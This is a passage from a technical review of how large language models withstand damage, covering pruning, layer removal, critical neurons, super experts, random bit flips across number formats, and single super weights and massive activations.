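Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) retested the idea in *Compressing LLMs* by deleting weights from Vicuna models without retraining them. Perplexity barely changed until 45% to 60% of the weights were gone. On trivia questions, though, every deletion method reduced performance by more than 5% of the original by the time 30% to 35% of the weights were gone. The pruned models did much better when the prompt included a document containing the answer, and they could still find it there with half their weights gone. Deletion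 therefore seems to erase stored facts before it affects the ability to read.

*Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) used magnitude pruning on tasks of graded difficulty and concluded that deleting small weights irreversibly harms performance on the hard tasks, and that the harm grows as more weights are deleted.

### Removing whole layers

Deleting one layer of a 32-layer model removes about 3% of its weights, but unlike random damage, it takes out a complete step of the computation. The model can survive this because each layer only adds to the hidden state, so removing one deletes its contribution and slightly changes the input to every later layer. The harm should be small if the layer changes the hidden state little and few layers follow it. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. They measured the angle between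 the hidden states entering and leaving each block of consecutive layers, removed the block with the smallest angle, and then briefly retrained the model to repair the damage.

"The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers" (Gromov et al., 2024) tested models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. MMLU accuracy stayed almost flat as layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing 20% of the layers in the first generation of Qwen models, 25% in Phi-2, 35% in Mistral-7B and 45% to 55% in the Llama-2 models. Retraining moved the threshold only slightly. The layers that mattered least were usually deep in the network, but removing the last layer was very harmful.

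MMLU scores underestimated the damage. In the repaired models, the loss on ordinary text rose steadily with each removed layer, without a sudden jump. GSM8K scores fell when any layers were removed.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) examined this weakness in models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, mostly with a quarter of the layers removed. Retraining the pruned Llama-3.1-8B on the intact model's answers restored about 90% of its accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tests that require written answers.

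They also retrained the pruned models directly for GSM8K, using solutions that the intact versions had written to its practice problems. This raised Llama's score from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% when intact. Mistral-7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% when intact.

Part of the cause was a loss of basic arithmetic. The researchers asked the models for the first token of the answer to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, which require no written reasoning. After pruning, average accuracy across three models was 29%. One pruned model set up a word problem correctly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364. Code also got worse. Removing layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B sharply increased the number of mismatched brackets. Summaries of news articles declined much less.

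Removing one layer can sharply reduce a model's mathematical ability. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, set all the weights of one layer at a time to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on mathematics fell by 60% to 80% without layer 15 or 18 in Llama or layer 23 in Qwen. The same layers were critical in chat versions and in versions trained for reasoning. On TriviaQA, removing any single layer lowered accuracy by no more than 10% to 30%, although the models could not write coherent text without certain early layers. The team overlaps with Shrestha's and used the same model families, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

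*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also found that mathematics questions depend on more of Llama-3.1-8B's layers than commonsense questions do. The losses it reported were much smaller, at most about 6 to 8 points for one early layer, but its mathematics test was multiple-choice.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how skipping a layer changes the computations of every layer after it. Layers in the second half of the models depended little on one another, which helps explain why later layers are easier to remove. Nearly all the layers in that half still affected the token the model was about to produce.

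### Damage to one matrix in a small model

In their main experiment, Roll and colleagues tested random deletion more finely, on five models with about a billion parameters each, including Llama-3.2-1B and its chat version. They deleted 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one matrix of one layer, then gave the damaged model 20 prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 112,426 responses for language problems that clinicians look for after brain damage, such as repetition and invented words.

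The type of matrix damaged made only a modest difference to how often responses had problems. After feed-forward damage, 59.4% of responses had at least one problem, compared with 56.8% after attention damage. Damage to the down-projection caused the most problems overall. These rates are hard to interpret on their own, because models without chat training often ramble or repeat themselves even when intact. Chat versions had 81% fewer problems.

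Depth mattered more, with damage to early layers doing the most harm and damage beyond about 70% of the way through the network having almost no effect. Model size also mattered. In a 7-billion-parameter model, damage to a single layer caused no detectable problems.

*Assessing the Effects of Corrupted Parameters in a Large Language Model* also found that the down-projection is the most vulnerable matrix in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but it found later layers more important than earlier ones. It used one dataset and scored how closely the answers matched a reference. Roll and colleagues tested three model families and many more outputs, so their result deserves more weight, but the studies may also disagree because they used different kinds of corruption.

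### Critical neurons

Random deletion rarely hits the most important parts of a model. Qin, Yu and colleagues searched for those parts in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026). They added random noise to each model's representation of a 30-token text 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. Then they set the top-ranked neurons to zero, one after another, until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

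A neuron here is one output of a component in one layer. Most of the critical neurons were outputs of the down-projection in layers near the start or end of the network. Zeroing one of these outputs has the same effect as deleting a whole row of the down-projection matrix, and each row in Gemma-7B contains 24,576 weights.

The search identified between 3 and 45 critical neurons in each model. Removing three neurons raised Qwen2.5-72B's perplexity from 10 to 22,400 and Gemma-7B's from 10 to 6 × 10²¹. Removing 45 from Qwen2.5-32B raised its perplexity only from 7.4 to 101. Three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks after their critical neurons were removed. Some of these benchmarks are multiple-choice, where guessing would earn some points, so the models had probably stopped producing answers that the scoring script could read.

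Qin and colleagues describe the three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B as three out of more than 1.1 billion. That total is hard to reconcile with the model's design, because counting every output of every weight matrix in its layers gives about 7 million. Three neurons are a tiny fraction of either total.

Zeroing up to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in three of the largest models raised perplexity gradually and modestly, averaged over ten trials. The effect also depended on the component. Zeroing the 1,000 top-ranked neurons in the gate- and up-projections of Qwen2.5-0.5B raised its perplexity only from 18 to 43.

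The critical neurons act as backups for one another. In Llama-3.2-1B, the search found four. Deleting any one of them raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and deleting any three raised it to at most 24.9, but deleting all four raised it to about 1.6 million. The 3-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. In some other models, deleting a single weight is enough to cause a collapse. Large weights are not necessarily critical, however. Subramanian and colleagues deleted weights from five models, choosing them only because they were large, and saw no measurable effect.

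### Super experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) found that a handful of experts in the early layers produce extremely large outputs, which create the massive activations that later layers rely on. The paper labels an expert "super" if its largest down-projection output is in the top 0.5% across all experts, exceeds a tenth of the overall maximum, and occurs in a layer where massive activations form.

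They then deleted the super experts. In a separate test, they deleted randomly chosen experts and averaged the results over five runs. The scores for the first three models in the table are averages over nine general benchmarks. The scores for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, cover five harder tests of science, mathematics and programming.

| Model | Super experts | Score, intact | Score, random experts deleted | Score, super experts deleted | Perplexity, intact → super experts deleted |
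|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2% | 70.4% | 55.0% | 8.7 → 59.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3% | 60.3% | 43.9% | 6.3 → 10.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8% | 67.8% | 49.4% | 3.8 → 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6% | 75.5% | 1.8% | 3.3 → 5.2 |

Whether this counts as collapse depends on the test. Without its three super experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B still scored 56% on MMLU, well above chance, but its GSM8K score fell from 89.6% to 42.4%. DeepSeek-R1 without its super experts solved none of the problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, although its perplexity rose by little more than half. Perplexity alone would lead one to underestimate the damage to DeepSeek-R1, but to overestimate the loss of multiple-choice accuracy in OLMo-7B.

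The random-deletion results show that most experts are dispensable on their own, but not how many a model could lose at once. Deleting a few experts out of thousands at random is a mild test, since most tokens never pass through them.

### Spare capacity and rare failures

Engineers often call large models redundant because they can remove much of a model with little loss in performance. Redundant here means that the model has spare capacity on average. Many weights and layers make small, overlapping contributions, so the model can lose some of them, but a few neurons or experts supply something that the rest of the network depends on and nothing else provides.

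The two properties are compatible because random damage rarely hits the critical parts. Randomly deleting 1% of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B would hit at least one of the three super experts about 3% of the time. Deleting 10% would raise that chance to 27%, but the chance of losing all three would be only 0.1%. The four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B are even safer, because the model breaks only if all four are deleted. Randomly deleting 10% of the neurons would remove all four once in 10,000 times, and deleting half would do so about once in 16, though losing that many neurons would also harm the model in other ways.

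A few random trials can easily miss such failures. If one in a hundred random patterns of damage is disastrous, ten trials will miss it about 90% of the time.

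## How many random bit flips does it take to break a model?

A single flip can break a model whose weights are 16-bit numbers, although most flips do nothing noticeable. Only one of the sixteen bits can turn an ordinary weight into an enormous one, and flipping that bit does not always break the model. A model stored as 8-bit integers usually survives hundreds of thousands or even millions of flips. In both cases the model is almost unharmed in most runs and collapses in a few, so an average over runs describes neither outcome.

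### What one flip does to a stored weight

The two common 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16, work like scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, several exponent bits set the scale, and the remaining fraction bits give the digits.

value = ± 2^(e − b) × (1 + f)

Here e is the whole number that the exponent bits encode, b is a fixed offset, and f is a fraction between 0 and 1. Float16 has 5 exponent bits, 10 fraction bits and an offset of 15. Bfloat16 has 8 exponent bits, 7 fraction bits and an offset of 127, so it covers a far wider range with less precision.

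A weight of 0.02 equals 1.28 × 2⁻⁶. In float16 its stored exponent is 15 − 6 = 9, or 01001 in binary. The top exponent bit is worth 16, so flipping it turns 9 into 25 and multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, to about 1,311. In bfloat16 the stored exponent is 121, or 01111001, and the top bit is worth 128, so flipping it multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, to about 7 × 10³⁶.

| Bit flipped in a weight of 0.02 | Result in float16 | Result in bfloat16 |
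|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Exponent bit worth 128 | (no such bit) | 7 × 10³⁶ |
| Exponent bit worth 64 | (no such bit) | 1 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Exponent bit worth 32 | (no such bit) | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Exponent bit worth 16 | 1,311 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Exponent bit worth 8 | 0.00008 | 0.00008 |
| Exponent bit worth 4 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Exponent bit worth 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Exponent bit worth 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
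| Highest fraction bit | 0.028 | 0.028 |

The top exponent bit is 0 for every number smaller than 2, which includes practically every weight, so flipping it nearly always makes the weight larger. As long as that bit stays at 0, no other flip can push the weight to 2 or beyond. Several of the other exponent flips in bfloat16 shrink the weight almost to nothing, which is like deleting it, and losing one ordinary weight barely affects a model. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for protecting the memory of AI chips, gives the limits for the remaining bits. A sign flip changes a number by twice its size. Flipping one fraction bit changes it by at most half its size, and flipping all of them changes it by less than its size.

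The int8 format has no exponent and stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127. Each group of weights shares one scale factor, which converts the whole numbers back into weights. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.06, or three standard deviations if s is 0.02. The scale factor is then 0.06/127, or about 0.00047, and a weight of 0.02 is stored as 42, which is 00101010 in binary. The top bit counts as −128, so flipping it turns 42 into −86 and the weight into −0.041. That shift of about 0.06 is the largest that a single flip can cause in this group. A group that contains an unusually large weight has a larger scale factor, so each flip in it changes a weight by more.

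### Why a large flip does not average out

One of the feed-forward matrices in a layer of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, or about 45 million weights. If a typical weight is 0.02, their squares add up to about 18,000. The flipped float16 weight is 1,311, and its square is about 1.7 million. That is some 95 times the sum for the whole matrix, and more than half the sum for a model with 8 billion weights of that typical size.

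Random noise largely cancels out, but an error this large has no others of similar size to offset it. If a row of that matrix has an alignment of 0.2 with its input and all the activations are of similar size, the correct output is about 44 times a typical activation. The flipped weight adds 1,311 times the activation it multiplies, which is about 30 times the correct output. If that activation is 0.5, one position of the hidden state rises by about 655, enough that all the others become negligible after RMSNorm.

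In bfloat16, the same flip adds a number around 10³⁶. RMSNorm squares it, which overflows even the 32-bit arithmetic that models usually use for this step, so the computed length of the hidden state is infinite. Dividing by infinity turns every entry into zero. In a Llama-style model, all the later blocks and the final scoring matrix would then work on zeros, so the model would give every token the same probability and could only guess on a multiple-choice test.

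Not every flip of the top exponent bit breaks the model. A float16 weight of 1,311 is harmless if it multiplies an activation that SiLU has pushed close enough to zero. A corrupted query or key weight can disrupt one attention head, but softmax keeps that head's attention weights between 0 and 1, which limits the damage. A flip in the token embedding table matters only when the corresponding token appears in the text. Small activations offer less protection in bfloat16, because multiplying 10³⁶ by a very small activation still gives a very large number.

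### From error rates to numbers of flips

Researchers usually report tolerance as a bit error rate (BER), which is easier to interpret when converted to a number of flipped bits. Eight billion 16-bit weights contain 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits, so a BER of 10⁻⁹ flips about 128 of them. One bit in sixteen is a top exponent bit, where flips are dangerous, so about 8 of the 128 flips are dangerous. When the expected number of dangerous flips is λ, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ).

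| Bit error rate | Flips in 8 billion 16-bit weights | Flips of a top exponent bit | Chance of at least one such flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹¹ | 1.3 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 13 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 128 | 8 | 99.97% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1,280 | 80 | practically 100% |

If most flips of the top exponent bit are fatal, a model of this size should begin to fail at an error rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ and fail almost every time at 10⁻⁹. Larger models have more of these bits, so a model with 70 billion weights would reach the same point at about a ninth of the error rate. Larger models are therefore more vulnerable to a given rate of bit flips, although they tolerate more Gaussian noise and more rounding.

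### Random flips in 16-bit models

Ko and colleagues' measurements fall close to those figures. They flipped random bits in bfloat16 versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B and scored each damaged model on ARC-Easy, repeating this 100 times at every error rate. The 8-billion-parameter model lost noticeable accuracy at an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰, and by 10⁻⁹ every run was at chance. Some runs of the smaller model collapsed at 10⁻¹⁰ and most did at 10⁻⁹. This roughly matches the probability of flipping at least one top exponent bit among its approximately one billion weights, which is about 10% at the lower rate and 63% at the higher one. The larger model was more fragile, as its greater number of bits would suggest.

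The agreement is less clear than it looks, because the experiment flipped bits in activations as well as in stored weights. In Llama-3.2-1B it exposed about 156 billion activations and only one billion weights, so more than 99% of the flips hit activations. A second test flipped only top exponent bits. At a BER of 10⁻¹¹ there were about 1.5 flips per run, and performance fell close to chance in 10 of the 100 runs. A flip would have hit a weight in only about one run in a hundred, so corrupted activations must have caused most of the collapses. The thresholds therefore apply to this mixture of faults, and a test that corrupted only the weights could give different ones.

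The same test gives a rough estimate of how often a flip of the top exponent bit makes a run collapse. If each flip independently has a probability q of causing a collapse, then 10 collapses in 100 runs, with an average of 1.5 flips per run, imply that q is about 7%, or one in fifteen. At a BER of 10⁻¹², there were 0.15 flips per run and one collapse in 100 runs, which gives nearly the same estimate. The probability is probably higher for flips in stored weights, since those errors persist.

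Flips of the sign and fraction bits had little effect until the error rate reached 10⁻⁵, ten million times the rate at which flips of exponent bits first caused a collapse. At 10⁻⁵, sign flips reverse about 10,000 of the model's weights, but the relative error energy is only 0.004%, far too little to hurt a model by itself, so any harm seen at that rate probably came from activations.

The language models broke down at error rates two to three orders of magnitude lower than the image classifier ResNet-50, which withstood a rate of 10⁻⁹ and failed in most runs at 10⁻⁷. The researchers suggest that attention, normalization and the running sum in the hidden state spread a single huge value through a transformer. That may well be true, but model size could also explain some of the gap. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so the same error rate flips about 320 times as many weight bits in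 Llama-3.1-8B.

Real memory faults often corrupt several neighbouring bits together. When Ko and colleagues drew faults from a mixture dominated by errors spanning 32 adjacent bits, the performance of both language models still dropped sharply at an error rate of around 10⁻¹⁰, and results varied even more between runs.

#### Which exponent bits matter

In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues at AMD (2026) tested the bits one position at a time. They mostly corrupted attention scores before the softmax, so these results also concern activations. In Llama-3-8B running in float16, flipping any one of the nine lowest fraction bits in every score raised perplexity by no more than 1%.

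Damage rose abruptly in the higher bits. Flipping the lowest exponent bit in 1% of the scores, which doubles or halves each of them, raised perplexity from 6.64 in the intact model to 6.81. Flipping the next bit instead, which changes a score by a factor of four, raised it to 7.01. Flipping the bit after that, which changes a score by a factor of sixteen, raised it to 98.6. Exponent bits below the top one can therefore also do harm once errors become common. The top bit stands out at very low error rates because flipping it once is enough to do harm.

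The same study compared bit flips with Gaussian noise of equal average squared error in an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Images made with the flips scored 28 to 40 decibels lower on a standard measure of image quality than images made with the noise.

Several defences therefore protect the exponent bits first. *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combined such protection with corrective retraining and reported a perplexity for GPT-2 that was 36 points lower than that of an unprotected copy.

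### One flip per run, and what the average hides

Huang and colleagues flipped a single random bit for each question in 13 tests, let the model answer, and repeated this ten times with new flips. Their three models ran in float16. When the flipped bit was in a stored weight and the fault was present while the model read the prompt, average accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.9 points on the nine multiple-choice tests and by 1.7 to 4.2 points on the four tests with written answers. When the weight fault appeared only as the model processed the last token of the prompt, accuracy fell less on the multiple-choice tests but slightly more on the written ones. The drop was 0.5 points instead of 1.4 on ARC, and 5.0 instead of 4.2 on HumanEval.

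A small loss, such as 1.4 points, could mean that every flip weakens the model slightly or that a few flips ruin it. The results for individual bits favour the second explanation. In Phi-3.5-mini, computation faults that flipped the top exponent bit lowered accuracy on BoolQ from 84.0% to 62.8%, a loss of 21.2 points. One random flip in sixteen hits that bit, so it should contribute about 1.3 points to the average loss, and the average over all bit positions was also 1.3 points. The other fifteen bits together seem to have contributed almost nothing, although the estimates for single bits are noisy, and some accuracies were higher than the intact model's.

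We can run a similar check for flips in stored weights. The three models averaged 76% on ARC, where guessing scores 25%. If every flip of a top exponent bit reduced a model to guessing and all other flips were harmless, the average loss would be 51/16, or 3.2 points. The measured loss was 1.4 points, as we would expect if a little under half of the top exponent bit flips reduced the model to guessing. On HumanEval, a programming test, the loss under the original assumption would be at most 42.4/16, or 2.7 points, but the models lost 4.2. Either flips of other bits also spoiled some programs, or the test is too small to measure such differences well.

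Flipping two bits in the same weight does about twice as much damage as flipping one. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 65.5% over the 13 tests when intact, 64.0% with one flipped bit and 61.9% with two. This is consistent with the damage coming mainly from flips of the top exponent bit, since two flips have two chances of hitting it.

Huang and colleagues also found that the model was most vulnerable to computation faults in the last three or four layers and in the down-projections. The effect of depth was small. On ARC, Phi-3.5-mini scored between 81.3% and 82.2% with a fault in any of its first 29 layers and about 80.3% with a fault in one of the last three. Their explanation is that later layers can partly correct an error, and an error near the end has few layers left to correct it. Corrupted weights might behave differently. When Roll and colleagues deleted weights at random, early layers were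 the most vulnerable.

Resilience differed clearly by number format, with quantized integers the most resilient, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. The bit layouts explain much of this order. Float32 and bfloat16 have the same exponent field, so flipping the top exponent bit changes a value by the same factor in both, but a random flip hits that bit half as often in float32 because it has twice as many bits. A random flip hits the top exponent bit as often in float16 as in bfloat16, but it multiplies the value by at most 65,536 instead of 2¹²⁸.

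With one flipped weight, a mixture-of-experts model from the same Phi family lost 0.7 points on ARC and 1.5 on BoolQ, while the ordinary Phi-3.5-mini lost 1.4 and 2.3. Only 20% to 30% of the mixture-of-experts model's experts were active on these tests, which means many of the flips fell in weights it did not use. But each model received only one flip, and the mixture-of-experts model has 42 billion parameters, eleven times as many as Phi-3.5-mini. At the same bit error rate it would have eleven times as many flips, which would more than cancel its advantage.

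### Random flips in 8-bit models

An int8 weight cannot become enormous, so flips in an int8 model behave more like noise. We can estimate their energy. Flipping bit j, counting from 0 to 7, moves the weight by 2ʲ steps, where a step is the scale factor Δ. If each bit flips with probability p, the average squared change per weight is

p Δ² (1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁷) = 21,845 p Δ²

With a range of three standard deviations on either side of zero, Δ = 3s/127, and dividing by s² gives

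E ≈ 12p

Three quarters of this comes from the top bit.

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped bits in int8 models at a BER of 3 × 10⁻⁴, for which E is about 0.4%. A typical run should therefore be less harmful than 4-bit rounding, for which E is 1.3%. They first tested OPT-125M, whose transformer layers contain about 85 million weights, or 680 million bits, so each run flipped about 200,000 bits. Most of the 500 runs, each with a different random seed, ended with a perplexity close to the intact model's, but 26 of them (5.2%) ended above 100, and the worst reached 6,442. That run alone adds about 13 points to the average perplexity over all 500 runs.

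They then ran 1,000 trials on each of four larger models. The last column of the table shows how many individually fatal bits would produce each model's failure rate. If K bits can each ruin the model alone, the probability that a run flips none of them is e^(−pK).

| Model | Flips per run | Runs with perplexity above 100 | Worst perplexity | Implied number of fatal bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | about 200,000 | 5.2% | 6,442 | 180 |
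| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 859,000 | 0.2% | 226 | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% | 153 | 3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% | 934 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% | 32,500 | 115 |

These estimates are crude, because a failure rate of 0.1% is one run in a thousand and some collapses may have needed several flips at once. But Liu and Chen traced some of the OPT-125M failures to single flips that reproduced the collapse on their own. So a model can usually withstand 15 million flips, but its 52 billion bits may include a few that would each make it collapse if flipped.

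All the traced flips hit weights that multiply the same input, number 706. Its activation reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero. Since the activation multiplies the weight error, a flip there does about 30 times as much damage as the same flip elsewhere.

Rotation tests that explanation because it spreads out large activations while leaving the number of flips and the typical size of a weight error about the same. When Liu and Chen rotated the four larger models and repeated the trials with the same random seeds, no run failed, and the worst perplexity was 15.5. A thousand clean runs cannot exclude a failure rate of one in ten thousand, but the drop from 3.4% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B is hard to explain by luck. If Qwen2.5-7B concentrates more of its computation in a few large activations than Llama-2-7B does, that could also explain why the two models had such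 different failure rates despite having the same number of bits.

As with random deletion, a handful of runs can easily miss such failures. It takes about 57 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse at OPT-125M's rate, and about 3,000 at Llama-2-7B's.

#### The rate at which every run fails

At higher rates, models collapse regardless of which bits happen to flip. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, tested int8 models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters to evaluate a method of hiding error-correcting information inside the weights. Without that protection, every model collapsed at a BER of 1%, the lowest they tried. Accuracy on MMLU and ARC-Easy was 24% to 26%, the level of guessing, at every nonzero error rate tested. Perplexity rose from 7.95 to about 390 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 7.72 to about 3,900 in Qwen2.5-7B, and to 950,000 in Llama-3.2-1B.

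The formula gives an E of 12% at this rate, between the values for 3-bit rounding (6%) and 2-bit rounding (33%), so we would expect a collapse. The actual error was probably smaller, because the perplexity tests flipped bits only in the layers that the method protects, which hold about 40% of the weights. That would put E near 5%, a little below the figure for 3-bit rounding. Llama-3-8B kept 39% of its above-chance accuracy under plain 3-bit rounding but none of it here, so flips seem somewhat more harmful than rounding for the same energy. Flips put most of their energy into a few large errors, while rounding limits every error to half a step.

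The larger models in this test had lower perplexities after damage, but size may not be the reason. Rahaman and colleagues used one scale factor per matrix in the models below 7 billion parameters and one per output in the larger models. A single scale factor has to be large enough for the largest weight in the matrix. If that weight is ten standard deviations from zero, E at a BER of 1% rises from 12% to about 135%, and no model could be expected to work.

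The limit for int8 weights therefore lies somewhere between 0.03%, where most runs were fine, and 1%, where none were. In a model with 7 billion weights, those rates amount to 17 million and 560 million flips. The 16-bit models failed at error rates several hundred thousand times lower, though that comparison includes flips in activations. The advantage of integers is consistent with a fault-injection study presented at the SC 2025 supercomputing conference, in which 4-bit and 8-bit models kept nearly all their performance.

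### One bit per weight

Binary weights are the extreme case of this trend. Each weight in a matrix is either +α or −α, so it takes one bit to store, and α is stored separately. Every bit flip changes a weight by the same amount, 2α, so the squared error is four times the squared weight. At a bit error rate of p, the energy E is therefore 4p.

Gao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories*, tested this on two binary versions of BERT. They were interested in memory chips that run at reduced voltage, which saves power but causes error rates that can reach 10%. They tested both versions on tasks with two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%, and averaged the results over five runs.

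The BinaryBERT version scored about 91% without errors. With 4-bit activations, its accuracy began to fall only above a BER of 5%, where E is already 20%, and reached 66% at a BER of 10%. With 8-bit activations, it began to fall above 2% and dropped to chance at 10%. The other version, BIT, lost 12 points at a BER of 10% with 8-bit activations, 7 points with 4-bit activations and 3.7 points with 1-bit activations. Gao and colleagues argue that coarser activations absorb more of the error, because a small change in a layer's result often rounds to the same value. BIT with 1-bit activations also started from a lower score, 85% instead of 90%, so it had less accuracy to lose.

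Flips in the first matrix of each feed-forward block did the most harm in both versions. More than two thirds of that matrix's outputs are negative, and the activation function that follows sets them to zero. An error that changes an output's sign therefore switches that entry on or off, much as 2-bit rounding does to the gates of Llama-3.1-8B.

These are small classifiers, and BinaryBERT could adapt to a very coarse grid during training. It was first trained with weights that could take only three values, and each weight was then split into two binary ones. An ordinary language model rounded to 2 bits after training has an E of about 33% and is useless, while BinaryBERT with 4-bit activations still answered two-thirds of questions correctly at an E of 40%.

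## Can a single parameter break a model?

Changing a single parameter can break some models. Deleting one particular weight out of about seven billion made the original Llama-7B produce gibberish, and changing one weight out of 13 billion had much the same effect on LLaMA2-13B. Models in which researchers have found such weights usually have between one and six, and some models seem to have none. These weights are so rare that random damage almost never hits them.

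### A normalization weight in LLaMA2-13B

An early case came from a search for the part of a model that handles language in general. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, retrained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA2 on six languages and identified the weights that changed least. Altering 1% of the smaller model's weights, all from this stable group, raised its perplexity on Chinese text to about 71,000. Altering a random 1% left it at 6.8, close to normal. They measured change during retraining relative to each weight's size, so the stable group probably contained most of the unusually large weights.

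They then disturbed one position of the hidden state at a time, in every layer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, two of the 5,120 positions, numbers 2100 and 4743, mattered far more than any others they tried.

After each RMSNorm, Llama models multiply every position of the normalized state by a learned weight, which is 1 at the start of training. Finally, Zhao and colleagues reset only the weight for position 2100 in the second layer to 1, and perplexity rose from 5.865 to 83,224. The same reset in the first layer, or at positions 2800 and 4200 of the second layer, changed perplexity by less than 0.01.

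The reset probably made the weight larger. Multiplying the same weight by 4 raised perplexity to about 258, and multiplying by 10 raised perplexity to 4,363. The reset did more harm than either, so the trained value was probably below 0.1, which would mean that training had almost suppressed position 2100 at that point in the network and the reset restored it to full strength. The experiment therefore resembles a flipped exponent bit more than a deletion.

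### Massive activations

The following year, Sun, Chen and colleagues reported enormous activations at the same two positions. On the first token of any text, LLaMA2-13B's hidden state has values of about −1,280 and −790 at these positions, while the median activation has a magnitude of about 0.4. They called such values massive activations, loosely defined as those with magnitudes above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. LLaMA2-7B has at most four in a short text, at positions 1415 and 2533 of the hidden states for the first token and the first full stop or line break. Some in LLaMA2-70B exceed 15,000.

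Setting the massive activations to zero as they first appear ruined LLaMA2-7B, as described in the section on measurement, while zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 other texts left LLaMA2-7B's perplexity at 5.47 and changed its average accuracy only from 68.95% to 68.94%. In LLaMA2-13B, zeroing raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, while using the averages left it at 4.88.

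So the model needs these values but does not use them to carry information about the text. They behave like a bias, a constant that a network adds regardless of the input. They also vary little across texts, with the largest one in LLaMA2-7B having a standard deviation of about 5.5% of its size. They are distinct from the outlier features that make activations hard to round, since none of the 35 outlier features in the two models shares a position with a massive activation.

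*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on much smaller models. Zeroing the four largest activations of a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare cut its accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, while zeroing four random ones left it at 63.7%. In Pythia-160M, zeroing the six largest cut accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%, while zeroing six random ones left it at 40.6%.

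They also have a theory that large activations protect a model from small disturbances. The activation function switches an entry on or off at zero, and a very large value in the hidden state pushes most of the function's inputs far from zero, so a small disturbance switches fewer entries. When they deliberately disturbed the input, 59% of the small GPT model's predictions stayed the same, but only 2% did after they removed the top four activations. If they are right, the few numbers that make a model easy to break also protect it from small errors elsewhere, though they did not test errors in the weights.

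### The super weight

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations back to individual weights using one prompt and no test data. They ran the prompt and looked at the values entering and leaving each layer's down-projection. In the third layer of Llama-7B, one input entry and one output entry were far larger than the rest. The weight connecting them, at row 3968 and column 7003, is the model's super weight. In models with several super weights, they deleted each one they found and repeated the search until the unusually large values had mostly gone.

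The study compared deleting the super weight with deleting 7,000 other very large weights, some of them larger. It scored the model on seven tests, including LAMBADA, in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy, seven tests | LAMBADA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 73.5% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights deleted | 69.2% | 69.9% | 6.08 |
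| Super weight deleted | 35.1% | 0.5% | 1,211 |
| Super weight deleted, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 12.8% | 721 |

Yu and colleagues describe the damaged model's accuracy as equivalent to guessing, which is nearly right. Four of the tests have four options per question, two have two, and guessing scores about zero on LAMBADA, so guessing would average about 29% across the seven tests. The damaged model kept roughly a sixth of the original model's margin above that average.

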